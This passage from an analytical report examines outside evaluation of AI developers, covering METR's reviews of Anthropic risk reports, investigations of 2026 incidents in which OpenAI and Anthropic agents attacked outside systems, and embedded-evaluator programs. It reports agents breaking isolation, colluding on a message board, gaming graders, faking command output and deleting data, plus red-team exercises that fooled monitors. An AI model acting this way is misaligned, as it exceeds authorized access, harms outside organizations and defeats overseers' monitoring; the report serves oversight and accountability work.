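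The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the relative difficulty of the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. On this evidence alone, a skeptic could argue there had been almost no acceleration.

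Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public models can still explain the data as a single jump followed by ordinary progress. The scores of newer, unreleased internal models fit that explanation less well. METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase by October, about 80 percent by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

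Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that important evidence was missing, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

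Anthropic's redactions make METR's finding easier to dismiss, because neither government officials nor other evaluators can examine the strongest reasons for METR's estimate. Anthropic evidently did not use the redactions to hide an unwelcome conclusion, since METR's finding was less comfortable for the company than its own statement in August. The reason Anthropic gave for them is also plausible, because a competitor would want a description of what speeds up AI research.

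### Whether the review led Anthropic to declare the threshold met

In an amended securities filing on November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic had already been moving in this direction, so the timing doesn't establish that METR was responsible. On November 6, Cotra reported that Anthropic had said earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before. The company's models were still improving, so it might have reached the same conclusion without any outside review. A company about to sell shares to the public also has legal reasons not to understate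 something so important.

However, the earlier filing does not rule out METR's influence. Anthropic had to read METR's text before publication to redact it, so it probably knew the conclusions when it wrote "may imminently meet". Its staff had also been answering METR's questions for more than two months, which could have changed their thinking well before METR had anything to publish.

Anthropic gave expected progress as its reason for accepting that it had met the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought that the threshold had "already been crossed". If that was because of progress Anthropic had already made, the company's August statement may have been out of date within weeks, or wrong from the start. Citing expected progress allowed Anthropic to accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that criticism of its statement. This may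 simply have been its honest view, since the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress.

METR's review most likely made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that the threshold had not yet been met, and perhaps brought the announcement forward by some weeks. Internal drafts could settle this. If they show that Anthropic's staff proposed declaring the threshold met before METR shared its conclusions, the review deserves little credit for the announcement.

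The announcement was a change in wording. In February, Anthropic had committed to writing more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that its models could not automate research. Such a report would help reviewers, but the risk would fall only if the company also changed how it develops or uses its models.

### An assessment that did not start from a company's argument

When METR reviews a risk report, it mostly considers the dangers the company chose to write about. Mowshowitz objects to this limit in Anthropic's August report, which lists eight ways that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. He points out that a company can prepare for all eight and still be surprised by a danger it didn't list.

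METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then judged for itself whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change as the models improved.

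This sounds more alarming than Anthropic's rating of very low risk for Opus 4.6, which METR endorsed during the same period. The two conclusions are compatible, because a few rogue agents that staff can easily shut down are not a catastrophe. But a reader who had read only the risk reports might not have realized that small rogue deployments were already plausible.

Because the assessment started from the danger, testing safeguards directly was also a natural step. It drew on the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, in which a METR researcher took the place of a misbehaving AI. The exercise produced a list of weaknesses, and METR (2026) later reported that the researcher had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's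 chain of thought. METR therefore thought current models would find such an attack very difficult.

The four companies could not veto the public report, although any of them could have left the project earlier without METR telling anyone. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. Because METR was not responding to a document from each company, its report does not provide the before-and-after record that the reviews of Anthropic do.

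### How much the paired reviews can establish

The table covers the four Anthropic reports, or sections of reports, that METR reviewed with the help of additional nonpublic evidence.

| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main disagreement | Change linked to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Risk very low but not negligible | Harmful reasoning might not appear in the chain of thought | Corrected its account of training pressure |
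| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Risk very low but not negligible | Tests might miss bad goals, and the limits on the model's abilities were poorly established | Revised arguments, so METR dropped eight issues |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Risk very low | The evidence was inadequate | METR expected two corrections to the text |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Risk low, acceleration below a factor of 2 | The models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Declared the threshold met in November, perhaps partly because of METR |

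METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of catastrophic risk all four times. The ratings may all have been correct, or METR may be too lenient. Both explanations are consistent with there having been no catastrophe so far.

All four reports come from one company that volunteered for review. A developer that expected harsh criticism would have less reason to ask METR for a review, so other companies' unreviewed claims may well be weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic's internal reviewers also read some of the same drafts and might have caught some of the mistakes without METR.

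METR was also the only outside reviewer, so if it tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it probably did so in all four reviews. Its close relationship with the industry adds to this concern. A second evaluator could examine the same private evidence before learning METR's conclusions, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. If the two disagreed, outsiders would learn how much a favorable review depends on who writes it.

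## Investigations of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. This gave investigators a real event to reconstruct, whereas risk reports mostly describe harm that AI models might do. OpenAI published its report on August 26. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, published the results of an outside inquiry the same day. OpenAI drew on that inquiry for its report, but the outside team did not see the report before it came out. By then, Anthropic had searched its own records and found that its models had also attacked outside systems.

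### What OpenAI admitted

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and others quickly demanded details. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, who called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to contribute computing worth $100 million to cyber defense. Executives at other AI companies also wanted more information. OpenAI promised a thorough review, with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, followed by a public technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the report within five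 weeks.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. In its technical report, OpenAI lists several warnings that came earlier.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agent activity on an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to the test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
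| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Repaired the service and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another security alert | Began stopping the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI therefore learned of the attack nine days after it began and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams saw agents breaking the rules. Hugging Face had announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

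In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have", a clearer admission of fault. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the warnings, so its account covers what the agents did in much more detail than why people let them continue.

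OpenAI also traced some of the behavior to its own training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the result. Agents probed computers and networks outside their tasks more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

The choice of test made matters worse, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47).

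OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. This is less convincing given its own evidence that two of the contributing behaviors, cheating and serious forms of unauthorized communication, had been increasing during training. But OpenAI also admitted that training had rewarded cheating, which outsiders could not have discovered and which makes the attack harder to dismiss as bad luck.

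No outsider has published a check of the admissions about training or missed warnings. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike's staff worked in support of OpenAI's outside lawyers. That arrangement can bring an expert's work under attorney-client privilege, so the public might never learn if CrowdStrike disagreed with OpenAI. OpenAI describes its safety committee's oversight of the response only in general terms.

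### What the outside inquiry established

The outside team, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), gave a much clearer picture of the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

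In its summary, OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to join the attack but gives no count, so readers might overestimate how common refusal was. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined it, even though agents recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. But the outside team found that many agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit. These agents expected an automated grader to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers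 they had. OpenAI's summary mentions both motives.

A company that responds to agents stealing solutions by hiding the solutions better would not stop agents from trying to deceive a grader. Such agents have a reason to falsify the records that investigators later rely on. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which agents had faked the output of some commands. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and they might have missed more skillful falsification.

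OpenAI, by contrast, said that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside team's finding, because the altered results were in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may keep separate logs for its monitors, or it may have been describing other attempts. Monitoring is one of OpenAI's main remedies, and a monitor that reads falsified records may miss an attack. The outside team had no mandate to check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the discrepancy was still unexplained when the reports appeared on the same day.

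### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI and the outside team agreed on seven questions on July 29, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test contributed to their behavior.

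OpenAI also limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the sighting in late May and the agents' later intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems. The parties agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The inquiry also did not cover how the behavior arose in training. It therefore examined only the agents, leaving OpenAI alone to assess its own conduct.

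Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader one, for a total of about 1,300. To check for gaps, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not withheld a large part of the record for the agreed period.

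METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. The transcripts were too long for its three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and often uncritically adopted the agents' perspective. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected any. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

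OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text.

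In one of the report's footnotes, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is candid, but it describes the pressure that critics of METR's independence, such as Gyges, worry about, since an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to go easy on the developers that invite it.

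The investigators nevertheless called the exercise an "excellent precedent". It is a good precedent for speed and access to raw evidence but a poor one for scope, though insisting on a wider inquiry might have meant no inquiry at all. A company with more to hide could cite it when offering investigators generous access to its models' behavior but none to its managers' decisions.

### The faults Anthropic found in its own records

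OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of about 141,000 test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A testing partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet.

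Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion into its systems. According to the AI Incident Database, however, neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the activity, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it, at least for a while.

Preparing for a planned inquiry by METR led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident in August. While assembling transcripts for the inquiry, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found all four known incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

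Finding all four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that detected only 47 percent of such incidents would find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known cases may also have been easier to detect than any that remain.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness.

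Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Clearer evidence that these systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had ended its attack after it identified its target as real. But it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

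Anthropic's self-review changed what it believed about its own models. The company found faults that nobody had accused it of, then replaced a fairly reassuring explanation of them with a worse one. These faults were more serious than the paperwork violations that companies mostly disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy. In one incident, Claude downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also admitted that its tests before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe.

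Disclosing its incidents may have been less damaging to Anthropic than it appears. OpenAI had just announced a larger incident, and Anthropic could point out that each of its own involved a single model, with no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic may have been candid partly because OpenAI's announcement had made other people more likely to look for similar attacks, which made staying silent riskier.

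Anthropic also chose which faults to look for. Representative Greg Casar had asked how often in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorized container. In a follow-up letter on September 2, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the company's reply "insufficient", saying that Anthropic had not answered this question, had not fully answered most of the others and had not released the logs Casar wanted. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident later that month. But in its larger search, the company looked for internet access, so it could have missed models that broke internal limits without going online.

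The incidents also led to a subpoena and, in September, a Senate hearing. A company can choose what to disclose when it answers a congressman's letter, but it needs legal grounds to withhold subpoenaed material.

METR's inquiry at Anthropic has broader terms than the one at OpenAI. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents by early December, so Anthropic was still the only source for the account of biased reasoning and recklessness.

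### The remedies, including slower training

Both companies announced changes by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the company's response to its own three incidents and to one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
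| Testing | Withdrew the test involved in the attack | Paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own |
| Isolation | Stricter limits on what agents can reach, with several independent barriers | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests |
| Monitoring | Required for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Software that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person |
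| Impossible tasks | Rewards for agents that recognize a broken task and stop | A request that testing partners confirm each task is solvable |
| Outside partners | Not a factor in the attack | A set of safety practices for every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards |

The slower training is the most expensive of these remedies and the hardest to dismiss as a change in wording. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. However, Astra's hacking abilities gave OpenAI a separate reason for caution, so it might have slowed down in August even without the attack.

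Under OpenAI's most promising change, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This directly addresses the mistake made in June, when on-call staff saw suspicious activity and decided that they did not need to stop the test. An outsider could check compliance by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the pause and reading the reasons for any exceptions.

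OpenAI also listed unfinished remedies under the heading "Changes made". It was still developing tools for halting tests across the company and had not finished its rules for escalating misbehavior. An outside review of these remedies would have been useful a few months later, but the August inquiry excluded all remedies.

Some of the work Anthropic describes began before the incidents, so it was not a response to them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month after finding that some encouraged cheating and that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' chain of thought. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. Anthropic suspects these flaws contributed to the incidents and says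 it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

The earlier security work had also neglected tests run by other organizations, and the three incidents happened during such tests. A review of Anthropic's internal systems could have been favorable and accurate but still missed its models' attacks on real companies.

### Whether the remedies worked

OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that agents can become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran these checks, and had used that knowledge to make its monitors better at detecting such behavior. An alert would also have prevented the attack only if somebody had acted on it, which did not happen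 in June.

Anthropic built a simulation that resembled the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent, which is still a high rate. Mythos 5 serves as a baseline, but the newer models differ from it in many ways, so the comparison can't show which change in training helped. Anthropic also cautions that behavior in a simulation may not match behavior in the real world.

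Anthropic reported that its new software for blocking actions caught the behavior reliably. But a separate monitor, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic gained no obvious benefit from reporting that weakness, which makes its favorable results somewhat easier to believe.

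The companies ran all of these tests on their own models. Outside evidence would need a baseline from before July, because a new model that rarely cheats might have cheated just as rarely without the new training.

An outside evaluator could provide that baseline by running the same scenarios on older and newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra from OpenAI, or Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. If newer models from companies without an incident improved just as much, there would be less reason to attribute the improvement to the remedies.

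Even a low rate of cheating can mean many cheating agents when a company runs them in large numbers. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If 1 percent of 10,000 agents cheated, that would be 100 agents. In July, a single agent's request for help started the message board that the others joined.

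## Access, payment and publication terms of outside evaluators

The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had good access to transcripts but no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each started a program that promised outsiders more. Both programs use *embedded evaluators*, outside evaluators whose staff work inside a company with continuing access to its systems. How much these evaluators can add to a self-review depends on terms that the company usually sets before they begin.

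### Six terms of independence

The most important terms are who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, what the evaluator can see, who controls publication, and whether a finding obliges the company to act. An evaluator can be independent on some of these but not others. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but can work inside one only by invitation.

The Gujarat trial suggests that how evaluators are chosen and paid affects how lenient they are. The scope of their work and their access limit which faults they can find, and whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else hears about those faults. Companies have been slowest to give up control over publication.

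Evaluators had much worse terms a few years ago. METR has asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* calls that work informal pilots or research collaborations, done under nondisclosure agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. Some later agreements required METR to submit reports for a company's approval. In its early 2026 pilot assessment, the four companies could remove their own confidential information but could not block the public report.

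Even if a company can't veto a report, an evaluator may hold back because it wants the company to invite it back. METR admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the pilot and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies' right to leave silently could also have distorted the results. Suppose ten companies join a project, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave. The public then reads about serious problems at one company in eight, or 12.5 percent, when the true share is 30 percent. METR named four participants, and outsiders can't tell whether any others joined and left.

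### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most ambitious promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow AI development, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

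On September 12, Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea", according to the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026). About two weeks later, Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

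The accord commits companies to much less than Amodei asked for. A company could apparently satisfy it by hiring one evaluator for one narrow test, and the government cannot enforce a moral obligation. The phrase "employee-like access" has been more useful, because critics can compare it with the access evaluators received.

### Anthropic's program

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

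Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The redaction right can still remove much of the evidence, as it did in METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check METR's reasoning.

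Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results, which readers of METR's redacted study cannot do.

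Accenture's role is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own standards, one of which is that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, that will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said in the partnership announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

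Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the conflict of interest remains. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. Anthropic sees this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how organizations use AI in practice. Accenture's work can give it both useful experience and a conflict of interest. A common fund would at least remove the direct payment.

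Evaluators without such a conflict have less money. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest $2 billion, which averages $200 million every six months, nearly three times as much.

### OpenAI's program

On November 16, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes an arrangement more restrictive than the one Altman had promised. The assessors will work on different aspects of safety, with access to some internal models and training processes.

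Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research disclosed that OpenAI had pre-approved certain employees for these conversations. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read the messages OpenAI's staff send one another on Slack.

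Limiting evaluators to a list of approved employees can hide a problem even if nobody intends it to. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a fault, and evaluators can talk freely to only 40. If the company picked those 40 at random, the chance that none of them knew about the fault would be about 44 percent. A company would more likely pick people who can explain its safety work well, and they may not have seen it fail.

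The lack of access to Slack messages matters for similar reasons. The least understood part of the Hugging Face case is why staff let the test continue after several warnings. Their messages to one another at the time would be better evidence than what they remember months later.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for testing its safety claims.

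Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone who had found a weakness during a security review later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But these risks are a better reason to log what evaluators read and keep model weights from them than to choose whom they may interview.

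An evaluation with a narrow scope can produce useful results. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. They needed access to the monitors but probably not to everyone's messages. Narrow tests can show that a safeguard fails, but not whether managers respond to warnings.

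| Term | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too | METR's donors, for its part |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Tests of models and safeguards | Different aspects of safety for each |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Similar to an employee's, as planned | Some models and training processes, pre-approved staff, no Slack |
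| Publication | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact | No agreed standard for reporting | OpenAI can supply statements on informal findings |

Neither company has publicly given an evaluator the power to delay a release or order a repair. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. It is fair that the company should answer for a failure, but this also means that evaluators can only advise it.

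Evaluators could gain more control over scope by agreeing on it among themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing every developer on three subjects: its internal incidents and whether training may hide evidence of worse behavior, whether its agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up its progress. If all evaluators asked for the same list, a company that refused one item would have to explain why.

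### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Koch, the company reportedly suspected them of sharing information with outside evaluators. Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

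The researchers dispute the accusation and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an OpenAI computing error had left available to her, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni had worked with executives and the board on a cross-company commitment to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing further evidence.

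Outsiders can't settle this from the two sides' statements. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because an employee who is unsure what counts as sharing too much will probably say less. Homewood and colleagues point to evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they have not reported to senior managers.

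A list of approved interviewees helps the people on it, who know that they may speak, but it makes things worse for everyone else. An alternative would be a written rule protecting any employee who gives safety information to an approved evaluator, with a separate rule for trade secrets unrelated to safety.

Koch concludes more broadly that a company under voluntary rules shares what it wants and hides the rest. The article cites later reports of OpenAI agents attacking other outside systems, including a German-language wiki, and says that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Slow disclosure weakens the case for letting the company decide what evaluators need to know, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to hide anything.

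### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges argues that METR would fail the standards accountants must meet. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and so might one whose managers had such ties. METR has disclosed social ties, and it also shares a research center, Constellation, with some AI companies' employees.

METR also has financial ties to AI companies, though they are less direct. It uses the companies' models for free, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. That foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended this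 tie, but adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had financed.

METR handles conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure and a varied group of donors. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to report any conflict it cannot remove. Its supporters include several large foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office. This variety makes any one donor less likely to influence its findings, but it does little about friendships, which can also soften a reviewer's judgment. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which would cost little and be more convincing than METR's own assurances.

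METR's repeated criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of its independence. A reviewer with no social ties to the industry might have been harsher, but might also have understood less. Almost everyone who can judge frontier models has worked with people who build them, so a strict ban on social ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

Gyges also considers METR, with about 35 employees, far too small to check a company that has thousands. Size matters less if evaluators can choose what to examine. A small team can check a simple rule, such as finishing tests before staff use a model, by drawing records at random. If the company breaks the rule in 5 percent of cases, a random sample of 59 records has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95).

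But evaluators have many questions to answer, and most take longer than checking two dates. *The situation we are in* quotes someone who evidently does this work and who describes METR and similar organizations as "woefully under-resourced". The speaker says these organizations are struggling to build tests quickly enough and to read all the safety claims developers make. New funding will help, but METR also has to find skilled people.

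The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out that bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank can't send them away. Anthropic, by contrast, can end METR's access. Gyges points out that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight. The best defense of the present arrangement as a first step is that Anthropic could start it within weeks, and no regulator with equal expertise exists yet, though this is a weak argument for going no further.

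### Publishing evidence before verifying claims

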